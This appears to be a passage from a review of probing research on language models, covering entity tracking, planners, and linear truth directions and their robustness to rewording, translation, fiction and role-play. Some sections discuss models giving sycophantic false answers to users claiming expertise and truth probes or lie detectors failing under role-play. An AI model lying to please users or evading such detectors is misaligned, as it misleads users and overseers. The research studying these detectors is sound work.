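To remove the shortcuts in the beaker data, Kim and Schuster designed a task with seven boxes, each holding up to three everyday objects. A text describes the boxes, then up to twelve operations put objects in, take them out or move them, and the model has to name what a given box contains. No single operation empties a box whatever its contents. They also tested models on wordings that shared almost no vocabulary with the examples or training data, using "containers" for "boxes" and "pick up" for "move". Fine-tuned T5 could often still track the objects. This is a kind of behavioural invariance, but it doesn't show that the internal representation stayed the same.

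Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used this task to find out when a model works out the contents. They studied Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B without fine-tuning. Every text ended with words such as "Box 1 contains the", and they trained three kinds of linear probe on the vector at the final "the":

| Probe | Number of probes | What each predicts |
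|---|---|---|
| Global | 100, one per object | which of the seven boxes holds the object, or that none does |
| Local | 100, one per object | whether the object is in the box that the question is about |
| Mention | 100, one per object | whether the text has mentioned the object |

Most of the 100 objects are absent from any one text, so a probe could score well by always predicting absence. The researchers therefore also scored the probes on mentioned objects alone. In CodeLlama-13B, the local probes were right nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The global probes stayed below 30 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for guessing. The mention probes did well, so the vector contained some information about objects in other boxes, but not their locations. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

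If the model had updated a record of all seven boxes as it read, and carried it forward in its latest vector, the global probes should have succeeded whichever box the question was about. Their failure suggests that the model gathers the contents of one box once the question names it. The local probes' success is weaker evidence than it seems, because they read a vector from which the model is about to write the box's contents. If the next word is "apple", the vector will naturally contain the information that the apple is in the box.

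A transformer may not need to carry everything in its latest vector, because it could store each box's updated contents at the last sentence about that box and fetch them by attention. Tang and colleagues looked for such records with probes at the box numbers in the operations. For CodeLlama-13B, these probes found only 29 per cent of the objects present, and only 13 per cent of their predicted objects were present. At the final "the", the figures were 63 and 57 per cent.

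However, this test used only the last layer, whose output isn't available to later positions. Probes that weren't limited to the last layer also did little better than chance at detecting a running record of what had happened to each object. The models' low accuracy is also a concern. With one operation on the box in question, Llama-3.1-70B gave the exact contents 28.8 per cent of the time in the format used for probing and 91.3 per cent of the time when the prompt included two worked examples. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that worked examples may change the mechanism.

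### Swapped boxes

Results from models that do solve their task are therefore especially useful. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied a simpler text with three boxes and one swap. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then someone swaps the contents of R and S. Two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B named the right object in at least 99 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 71 per cent.

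Earlier work had found that language models tag each box and its object with a shared marker. Number the markers 0, 1 and 2. A model could respond to the swap by attaching new markers to the boxes or objects. Or it could leave them alone and, when a question arrives, apply the rule

ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2.

For a question about Box R, the model then starts from marker 0, the rule changes the marker to 1, and the model retrieves the sock, the object tagged 1 in the original description.

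The results favour the second account. Patching showed that information about the sock went from its first mention directly to the end of the text in later layers, without passing through the swapped boxes' names. Oh and Demberg then copied activations from a text with a different swap. Copying at the full stop after the swap affected the answer for only one box, but copying at the final colon affected all three answers.

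The colon's stronger effect is expected because the model writes its answer from that position. The full stop's weak effect is more informative, although an updated state might be spread over several words of the swap sentence. Editing the markers in a group of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B gives more direct evidence. Shifting the marker that the heads look for moved their attention to the other box or object in 47 per cent of cases, against 6 per cent for a random shift. Gemma-3-12B showed the pattern only weakly, and the Llama models seemed to rely mostly on markers in the text being searched.

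### A tag that removes an object everywhere

Removing an object is harder to study than adding one, because success means a word does not appear. Tang and colleagues first compared texts with and without a removal. Including "Remove the apple from Box 1" lowered "apple" relative to other objects in CodeLlama-13B's ranking of possible next words. The drop was larger when the question was about Box 1 than when it was about another box, but it occurred in both cases.

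They then trained probes to classify an object as absent, present or removed. In a removal sentence, the probes could decode "removed" at both the object's name and the box number, and somewhat better at the number. Next they erased the information that these probes used. Erasing it at the object's name in an early layer made the model list the removed object again, while erasing it at the box number had no such effect. The model therefore used the information at the object's name, even though the information at the box number was easier to decode. The information it used marked the object as removed but didn't record which box it had left.

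Such a tag gives correct answers in the original task, where each object occurs only once. Suppose Box 0 contains a coin, Box 3 contains a key and another coin, and someone removes the coin from Box 0. Box 3's contents haven't changed, but if the removal tags "coin" as gone everywhere, we would expect the model to answer incorrectly that Box 3 contains only the key.

The researchers tested 300 texts of this kind and 300 for each of two other cases. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the model wrongly left out the object, and the percentage of those errors that disappeared when the researchers erased the tag in the best single layer.

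| Case | CodeLlama-13B, error | Llama-3.1-70B, error | CodeLlama-13B, fixed | Llama-3.1-70B, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and one loses it | 56 | 27 | 73 | 74 |
| The text removes an object from a box that never held it | 84 | 49 | 66 | 59 |
| The text removes an object, then puts it into a box | 62 | 1 | 24 | 50 |

Both models make the predicted error about the coin, the smaller one more than half the time. But CodeLlama-13B often leaves out some of a box's contents even without the tag, so the error rates alone don't show whether the tag caused the omissions. The repairs are better evidence, since erasing the tag brought the object back in about three quarters of the failures. The second case is less clear because the instruction contradicts the description, and a person might also wonder which was mistaken.

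Llama-3.1-70B almost never made the error in the third case, so it must have some way to override the tag when a later sentence puts the object back. The tag is therefore only part of how that model handles removal.

### Whether the beaker and box studies conflict

One study reports that language models represent changing states, while the other reports that they don't update states as they read. Both results could be correct because the experiments differ.

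| | Li, Nye and Andreas | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | predict the next instruction or game text | name the contents of one box |
| Models | BART and T5, 139 and 220 million parameters | Gemma, CodeLlama and Llama, 2 to 70 billion |
| Fine-tuning on the task | yes, in the main experiments | none |
| Main probe position | the words that describe each object | the last word of the question |
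| State | the condition of each beaker or object | all seven boxes in one vector, or the box in question |

The most important difference is that an encoder processes the whole text at once, while CodeLlama and Llama process it from left to right. An encoder's vector at "the third beaker has 3 red" can include information from a later instruction to drain it. In CodeLlama and Llama, the vector at those words can't depend on later text, so the beaker probe would fail on them. The probe's success on an encoder also doesn't show that BART or T5 updated anything step by step, because the encoder has all the instructions available when it computes the vector. The beaker results are compatible with gathering information from the whole text in parallel, as Tang and colleagues propose for boxes.

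The tasks also require different information. A model that predicts the next Alchemy instruction benefits from representing which beakers are empty, since the instruction could involve any of them. A model that has to complete "Box 1 contains the" needs only the contents of Box 1. In *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, Li, Cao and Cheung (2024) argue that many disagreements over probing arise because researchers look for a complete state when the task needs only an abstraction of it. For instance, a model can count the objects in each box without tracking which objects they are, but then it can't predict what will happen when someone moves the key.

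They formalise this with a function φ that maps full states to simpler ones. The coarsest useful φ for a task satisfies

if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then the best action in s₁ is also the best action in s₂.

A finer φ also preserves how states change. In the experiments, a language model had to move objects between containers until they matched a target arrangement. Models that did this reasonably well, after fine-tuning or stronger pretraining, kept mainly the information needed to reach the target and discarded much of the rest. Fine-tuning on a task can thus make a model's representation of the world less complete.

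The two studies' measurements are therefore consistent with each other, but they conflict with the broader interpretation that a language model keeps an up-to-date record of everything a text describes. Neither study provides good evidence for that interpretation.

### State computed on demand

A transformer can attend to the original sentences at any time, so it can work out an object's current state when a question requires it, without keeping a running record. Similarly, a shop clerk without a running count of stock can calculate the correct number of any item from the opening inventory and a list of deliveries and sales.

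Computing a state late is therefore no reason to deny that a network has a world model. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that neither models nor people can track every possible state of an environment, so a complete record is also too high a standard in general. But it adds that transformers can be unreliable even when there are few possibilities and nothing is random.

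The contents of the queried box, decoded just before the answer, are a poor candidate for a world model. They might count as local in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, but they fail the requirement that no simple function recover the state from the output, because the output is itself the state being decoded. The stored markers and the rule for swaps are better candidates because they are internal steps that don't appear in the answer, and because editing the markers redirects retrieval in at least one model.

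For such a mechanism to match the world, its rule for combining sentences must give the right state in every case, as the clerk's arithmetic does. The removal tag doesn't, because removing a coin from one box counts as removing it from every box. This is a stronger objection to calling the mechanism a world model of boxes than the fact that it works out the state only when a question is asked. A mechanism that did the same but recorded which box had lost the coin would not make this error.

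### Valid actions in language-model planners

Planning should create a stronger need to track states, because whether an action is possible depends on all the actions before it. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on two standard puzzles. In Blocksworld, a robot arm restacks blocks one at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In Logistics, an aeroplane delivers packages between cities. Given a starting state and a goal, the models wrote a list of actions.

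The researchers stopped each plan at a random step and appended every possible next action in turn, valid or invalid. A linear probe classified each appended action as valid or invalid from the model's activations at that action. Separately, the researchers ranked the actions by the probabilities the model gave to their words and counted the plans in which every valid action ranked above every invalid one.

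The probes were almost perfect from the middle layers on, regardless of which plans the model was trained on. The probabilities depended heavily on the training data, as this table of percentages shows. The last column is for harder Blocksworld problems, with more blocks than the three to five used in training.

| Training plans | Valid actions all ranked first, Blocksworld | Valid actions all ranked first, Logistics | Goals reached with six blocks |
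|---|---|---|---|
| Random valid actions | 80 | 82 | 0 |
| Random valid actions, never returning to an earlier state | 36 | 33 | 53 |
| Efficient plans from a planning program | 9 | 4 | 59 |

All these models solved nearly every problem of the familiar size, so the low percentages don't indicate poor planning. Training on efficient plans does not require a model to give a valid but pointless action more probability than an impossible one. The ranking therefore measures what the model would write as well as whether it distinguishes valid from invalid actions. It is also strict, since one misplaced action makes a plan fail.

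The probes for the state itself were less successful. They decoded almost perfectly whether the robot arm was empty, but often failed to decode which block was on which. Yet the validity probe did well on actions like "unstack A from B", which are valid only if A is on B. The model may work out that relation once the action mentions the two blocks, much as the box models gather a box's contents once a question mentions that box. Emami and colleagues suggest another explanation for the failures, that some facts are true so rarely that a probe has few positive examples to learn from.

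On problems with six to ten blocks, the model trained on random actions reached none of the goals, but the validity probes still did well on it. The researchers probed only fine-tuned models, so their results don't show how much of the decodable information was there before fine-tuning. They also did not edit the activations to test whether the planner uses this information. One such test would change "arm empty" to "holding block A" in the middle of a plan. If the planner relies on that representation, its next action should change from picking up a block to putting A down or stacking it.

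## True and false statements under rewording, translation and fiction

The probes on planners sorted actions into valid and invalid ones, and other researchers have trained probes to sort statements into true and false ones. A truth probe can show whether a network's activations reflect where Paris is when it processes "The city of Paris is in France", though it doesn't decode the location itself. If the network represents geography, the sorting should not depend on the statement's wording. Herrmann and Levinstein include this in the coherence they require of beliefs. A network that has only stored familiar sentences has no basis for sorting unfamiliar versions of them.

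### A truth direction and its trouble with "not"

In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark presented evidence that language models separate true from false statements along a single direction in activation space. They trained linear probes on simple statements about one subject and tested the probes on statements about another. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares their published results with those of a classifier trained on only the words and letter sequences of the same statements. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing scores 50.

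| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words and their English translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities and countries, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| Cities and countries, without "not" | Cities and countries, with "not" | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

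The first two results are impressive because comparisons of size share almost no vocabulary with translations. The last row shows how a probe can go wrong. A classifier that uses only wording can learn that "larger than" statements tend to be true when they begin with a large number, but the same cue consistently gives the wrong answer for "smaller than" statements. The probe on the 13B model, which scored 7 per cent, may have relied on a similar cue.

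Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had found a related failure in the nonlinear truth probes of Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which did not work on negated versions of the statements they were fitted to. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trace this failure through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They build on a proposal by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that the activations contain two relevant directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a statement without "not" and −1 for one with it. Leaving out everything else, the activations are then

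a = τ t_G + τp t_P.

The general direction t_G follows truth. The other direction, t_P, follows truth in plain statements and its opposite in negated ones. It might encode whether two names belong together, since Paris goes with France whether or not the sentence contains "not". In plain statements p is always +1, so a probe trained on them can't tell the two directions apart and may simply add them, w = t_G + t_P. If they are at right angles, its score is

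w · a = τ(|t_G|² + p|t_P|²).

When t_P is longer than t_G, this has the wrong sign for negated statements, so the probe misclassifies every one of them.

Poulis and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 10, probes fitted to plain statements about cities had an AUC (the chance of scoring a random true statement above a random false one) close to 1 on such statements and close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, probes fitted in the same way worked on both. In layer 7, the polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth, and the general truth direction t_G for about 10 per cent. The two were about equal in layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and t_G dominated after that. A probe's failure on negated statements in an early layer therefore doesn't show that the network never gets negation right.

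### Carrying over an old probe or training a new one

A researcher can test whether a truth representation survives rewording by applying the existing probe to the reworded statements or by training a new probe on them. Failures in the two tests mean different things, although people often describe both as tests of generalisation.

As in the lamp example, a probe trained on the original wording can fail on the new wording because the network represents the property differently there or because the probe relied on an incidental cue. If a new probe trained on the new wording also fails, the activations at that point no longer separate true from false in a form that such a probe can use. This is stronger evidence of a weakness in the network than the first failure alone, provided that the statements still mean the same and the new probe had enough training examples.

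Success with a probe trained on the new wording doesn't establish invariance, because the network could use a different direction for each wording, as it did for Othello boards in a scrambled notation. The probe can also pick up cues in the new wording. Garg's classifier, which never uses a language model, sorts "larger than" statements into true and false with 99 per cent accuracy when trained on statements of that kind.

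Poulis and colleagues found a clear case in which the two tests disagree. They fitted a probe to statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" and applied it to similar statements about five cities. Its AUC was 0.57, barely better than chance. A new probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about whether those statements were true that the first probe couldn't extract. With two cities the network may only need to check that both are in the same country, whereas with five it has to count.

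### Typos, inverted sentences and translations

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) retrained the probe because they wanted to test the network, not the old probe. They studied ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. One of their four datasets, True-False, consists of plain statements about subjects such as cities and animals. The others, MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, are multiple-choice tests, so the researchers combined each question with one of its possible answers.

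They then altered the statements in several ways:

- between one and five random typos;
- stray punctuation marks, as often as every five characters;
- negation, which reverses whether a statement is true, so that the labels change too;
- the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, as in "Much to learn, you still have";
- machine translation into French and Spanish.

For each altered dataset, they trained a linear and a nonlinear probe on the activations at the last token. They also asked the model directly whether each statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

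To measure how unfamiliar a text was, they used perplexity. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N, this is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Haller and colleagues checked this measure on OLMo, whose training data are public. Higher-perplexity versions of the True-False statements tended to contain word sequences rarer in those data, with a correlation of −0.69.

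On the unaltered True-False statements, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, and Haller and colleagues summarise the fall by a slope. They plot one point for each version of a dataset, with average perplexity on one axis and AUC on the other, and fit a straight line. A slope of zero would mean that unfamiliar wording makes no difference. These are some of the slopes for the nonlinear probe:

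| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |

Haller and colleagues describe these slopes as standardised, but they are not correlations. Some are below −1, which would be impossible if both quantities had a standard deviation of 1. The slopes are therefore useful for comparing models but don't directly give the loss in AUC. A slope can also be steep because perplexity hardly changed. Some of the steepest slopes by topic are for history questions in MMLU, which are about ten times as long as those in sociology, so a few typos would change their average perplexity very little.

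Haller and colleagues conclude that the representations degrade in every model. This seems right for Llama and OLMo, but all four slopes for the smaller Gemma model are within about one standard error of zero. Flat slopes don't prove robustness, since a probe that starts near chance has little room to fall. The researchers therefore left the smallest Llama model, which had an initial AUC of 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes.

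### Whether the altered statements still mean the same

One objection is that some alterations destroy the meaning. Changing one letter turns "Tehran is in Iran" into "Tehran is in Iraq", which is false but would still be labelled true. Most random typos do less harm, but five in a short sentence can make a name unrecognisable, so that nobody could tell whether the statement is true. Haller and colleagues accept that their alterations are not all natural and explain that reliable paraphrases are hard to produce automatically. They also repeated the test using only the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly, and the AUC fell about as steeply. But the model had answered the unaltered questions, so this doesn't show that the altered ones were still readable.

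The result for translation is open to the same objection. For Llama 3.1 8B on True-False, translation lowered the AUC a lot but hardly raised perplexity, so unfamiliarity as they measure it can't explain the drop. A fluent mistranslation could lower the AUC in this way without raising perplexity much. The drop may also have occurred because they chose the layer that worked best on the unaltered statements and used it for all the others. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes decodable in later layers when a statement takes more work to check, and perhaps the same happens when a statement is garbled or in a foreign language.

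Negation made no difference to the AUC of either retrained probe. Haller and colleagues infer that the failure found by Levinstein and Herrmann was a fault of the old probe. That inference is fair, but it doesn't show that the network had computed the truth of the negated statements. The new probe was trained only on negated statements, so it could have used t_P with its sign reversed, and learned that a sentence with "not" is false when the two names belong together. Ruling this out requires a single probe that works on both kinds of statement, which Poulis and colleagues found in the middle layers.

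The study is good evidence that how well several models separate true from false statements depends on surface form, but it is a poor measure of how much knowledge is lost. A stronger version would first have people judge the altered statements, then use only those they could still understand.

### Paraphrases, mixed languages and chat formatting

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, measured how ordinary paraphrases affect a model's answers, without using probes. One language model reworded about 600 school science questions, and another answered both versions. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 percentage points, for example from 84 to 74 per cent for Mistral-7B on the easier questions. Some of the paraphrases added or dropped information, so the true effect of rewording is probably smaller.

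Two studies applied probes fitted to the original wording to paraphrases and got opposite results. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), an "honesty direction" fitted to the original questions had an AUC of at least 0.9997. On paraphrases of held-out questions, its AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five architectures, even when the paraphrase only replaced some words with synonyms. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe fitted to original answers still had an AUC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions.

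Neither result settles the matter. The models in the first study had been fine-tuned on incorrect answers, so its direction is not an ordinary truth probe. The paraphrases in the second study only added a stock phrase such as "To be precise" before an unchanged answer, so they tested only whether a probe can ignore the added phrase.

The evidence on language is somewhat better. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) reports on probes trained on English or Hindi to detect false answers in three models, then applied unchanged to Hinglish, which mixes the two languages. Their AUC on Hinglish was between 0.876 and 0.991, usually within 0.05 of a probe trained on Hinglish. This makes it less likely that a change of language must break the representation, and somewhat more likely that translation errors contributed to the drop in Haller and colleagues' experiment. However, probes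 trained and tested on English reached only 0.77 to 0.84, and it isn't clear why the Hinglish answers were easier to classify.

Formatting can also shift a probe's scores. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe fitted to plain statements and applied to the same kind of statement in chat format. The probe's direction still separated true statements from false ones, with an AUC of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B, but the scores shifted as a whole, so the original threshold did not carry over. AUC doesn't reflect such a shift because it depends only on the order of the scores.

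An instruction can also change the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, probes trained on these prompts were almost at right angles to probes trained on the bare statements. In some layers, the probes trained on bare statements did much worse on the new prompts. The network may process a statement differently when it is instructed to judge it.

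### Fictional and invented statements

A statement can be true in a story and false, or meaningless, outside it. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied 21 models using statements about city locations, medical treatments and word meanings. Some statements concern real things, and others come from fiction, such as one that places Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants, in the Pacific Ocean. A third group uses invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

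The researchers trained a linear probe to separate real truths from everything else. They then relabelled the fictional or the invented statements as true, retrained the probe and counted retractions, which are real truths that it no longer classified as true. The share of retractions was below 2 per cent for cities, below 4 per cent for medicine and below 8 per cent for word meanings. In a parallel experiment, they put 100 fictional or invented statements in the prompt and asked the model whether a real truth was true, false or neither. For cities, the median share of retractions was about 52 per cent after invented statements and 27 per cent after fictional ones.

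Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar content disturbs a model's judgements more than familiar fiction does. The models' answers support this for cities and word meanings, although a model might also treat 100 statements about imaginary places as a sign that the task isn't about the real world. The probe results are weaker evidence of stability, because the real true statements kept their labels and a probe with thousands of weights may well be able to classify a second group of statements as true without changing how it classifies the first.

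The experiment can't show whether a probe fitted to statements about the real world would work on a story. The fictional statements are single sentences in the same form as the real ones, rather than passages from a novel, and the probe was retrained on new labels each time.

### Probes carried between news, stories and conversations

A direct test of whether a truth probe works across genres would fit it to, say, encyclopaedia sentences and apply it unchanged to news, fiction and dialogue. Such tests appear to be scarce. The closest ones mostly measure whether a source text supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true.

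O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, gave Gemma 2 9B a news article followed by a sentence that the article either supported or didn't. A linear probe trained on one collection of news summaries worked almost as well on another. For short stories, they trained a separate probe to find endings that contradict the plot, such as a bald character going for a haircut. It scored 0.75 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, compared with 0.97 and 0.99 for the news probes.

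*Grounding Probes* (2026) covers more genres. Its probes, trained on one dataset and applied unchanged to another, had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The training data contained no dialogue, which could explain the drop there, but it did contain summaries, so sharing a genre did not guarantee transfer. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that some probes trained on benchmark questions remain useful for checking open-ended text about people, books, cities and films.

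In the most informative study of conversation, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe for factual answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They then followed its scores through conversations with Gemma 3 27B. A user who declared that it was opposite day could reverse the scores within a few turns. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data to find a direction that followed the facts whichever answer the user wanted.

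Even this direction reversed in role-play. In one scripted conversation, the model's character talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers to questions about the conversation's topic above true ones, while its scores for basic science stayed roughly the same. Conversations that the model had not written also had this effect, but a science-fiction story explicitly presented as a story had a much weaker one.

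*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also reports that a standard truth probe did little better than chance when a model played characters who hold false views. Reading the activations at the end of the model's turn, instead of at the end of the statement, was enough to improve the probe's performance markedly.

Whether such a reversal is a failure depends on what the probe is meant to track. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) distinguishes truth about the world from truth within a context, which can include fiction. A probe that follows the chakra conversation fails to detect real-world truth, but it may correctly decode what is true in the role-play. Any test on fiction would have to specify in advance which kind of truth the probe should track. It could put "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" and "London is in England" in the same passage and check whether one direction classifies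 only the second as true.

### Which kinds of truth share a direction

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, using statements that are true by definition, by experience, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. They count "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, whereas Dies and colleagues would not. In Llama 3.3 70B, linear probes trained on any one kind of statement transferred well to the other four. A probe fitted to facts about the real world can therefore also separate true from false statements about a fictional one, at least when they are single sentences presented without a surrounding story.

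Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored an AUC of only about 0.55 on two further datasets. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise, which the researchers call sycophantic lying. In the other, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers label the true ones as lies.

In the other direction, a probe trained on the pretend-dishonest statements had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths. This is well below chance, so the probe did pick up something related to truth. Its training labels had the opposite sign, and reversing its output would give an AUC of about 0.72.

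Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the datasets, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best probe trained on a single one. They infer that general truth directions exist alongside domain-specific ones, and that a probe trained on one domain usually finds a mixture of the two. This is their reply to papers such as *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), which found that probes for general knowledge transferred to each other but those for biology and mathematics did not.

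A probe can fail to transfer between two kinds of statements even when they share a representation, as the equation for negation shows. In that equation, the direction t_G is the same for plain and negated statements, but a probe trained only on plain ones can get every negated one wrong because it has also learned t_P. Training on both kinds fixes this, since t_P then no longer predicts the label.

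However, a probe's success on all domains together doesn't prove that they share a representation. Suppose the activations are τu₁ in one domain and τu₂ in another, where u₁ and u₂ are at right angles. A probe along u₁ gives every statement in the second domain a score of zero. But a probe along u₁ + u₂ gives scores of τ|u₁|² in the first domain and τ|u₂|² in the second, so it sorts both correctly even though it only combines two unrelated directions.

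Leaving a domain out of the joint training would help to distinguish these cases, because a sum of unrelated directions shouldn't work on a domain that contributed nothing to it. Marks and Tegmark's probe, trained on statements about cities with and without "not", passes a test of this kind, with at least 96 per cent accuracy on negated translations. Ying and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets also worked on new tasks. A shared direction is therefore likely for simple factual statements, but there is much less reason to expect one for sycophancy. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new types of deception.

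The angle between two probes is not a reliable guide either. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports that most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. But activations vary mainly along a few directions, fewer than 100 of 8,192 in Ying and colleagues' data, and two probes can differ in all the others without affecting the result. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test data:

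cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B).

This measure predicts almost perfectly how well a probe transfers (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity). This close fit is partly expected, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B separates true from false statements almost perfectly in its own domain, another probe's agreement with B is nearly the same as its accuracy there.

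The evidence that a network uses a truth direction is weaker for the general direction, which works across domains, than for directions specific to one domain. Ying and colleagues added both kinds to the activations of Llama 8B while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. The domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by an average of 0.05, or about 5 per cent in the ratio itself. The general direction lowered the logarithm by 0.07. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be only a sum of specific ones, which a probe can decode but the network does not use as a unit.

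## Graphs learned from a prompt that are represented but not used

Truth probes are used to find something a model learned in training, so nobody knows exactly what structure the model's activations should have. If researchers invent a structure for a single prompt, they know it completely, and it can't have been in the model's training data. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) did this with words on a grid.

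### A walk on a hidden grid

They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. A program repeatedly moved to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour and listed each word it reached, as in "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The prompt contained only this list. At each step, Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next word, and its score was the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours.

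To look for the grid inside the model, Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over its recent occurrences. They plotted the 16 averages along their first two principal components, the directions in which the averages vary most. When the walk was long enough, the points in layer 26 formed a slightly distorted 4-by-4 grid. The same method recovered rings and hexagonal lattices.

When the days of the week were placed around a ring in a new order, the first two components still showed their usual order. The new order appeared in the third and fourth components, so a plot of only the first two would have missed the structure that mattered for the task. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order.

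### Dirichlet energy

Park and colleagues measured how well activations fit a graph by their Dirichlet energy,

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²,

where xᵢ is the average activation vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. The sum counts each edge twice, once in each direction.

Take four words around a square, in the order apple, bird, sand, milk. Apple's neighbours are bird and milk, but not sand. Suppose that each activation vector has only two numbers:

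| | Activations match the square | Bird and sand exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| bird | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| sand | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| milk | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Squared lengths of the four edges | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 2, 1 |
| Dirichlet energy | 8 | 12 |
| Energy divided by the sum over all pairs | 8/16 = 0.50 | 12/16 = 0.75 |

The energy would also be zero if all four words had the same activations, which would then contain no information about the square. Dividing the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words rules out this case. For unrelated activations, the ratio is on average the share of pairs that are neighbours, which is 4/6 here and 24/120 on a 4-by-4 grid.

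As the walk got longer, the energy fell, and it reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues infer that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict. They also edited the activations at the last word to match another word's along the first three components. On the grid, the top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 68 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent without the edit. They describe this as a partial causal effect.

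### Copying as a rival explanation

A model can do well on this task without an internal grid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) points to a well-known mechanism made of two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each position. Induction heads use that information to find earlier occurrences of the current word and copy the word that followed. If "bird" once followed "apple", the model predicts "bird" when it next reaches "apple", which is always a legal step on a random walk.

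The same heads could produce the grid in the plots. Let a, b, c and d be unrelated activation vectors for apple, bird, sand and milk, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. All pairs are then equally far apart. Now add to each word the average of its two neighbours, as previous-token heads roughly do over a long walk:

apple: a + (b + d)/2  bird: b + (a + c)/2

sand: c + (b + d)/2  milk: d + (a + c)/2

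The difference between apple and bird is now (a − b − c + d)/2, with a squared length of 1. The difference between apple and sand is a − c, with a squared length of 2. The other pairs follow the same pattern, so the four words form exactly the square in the table, with a ratio of 0.50. Arditi ran this mixing step on 16 random vectors and got a clear 4-by-4 grid.

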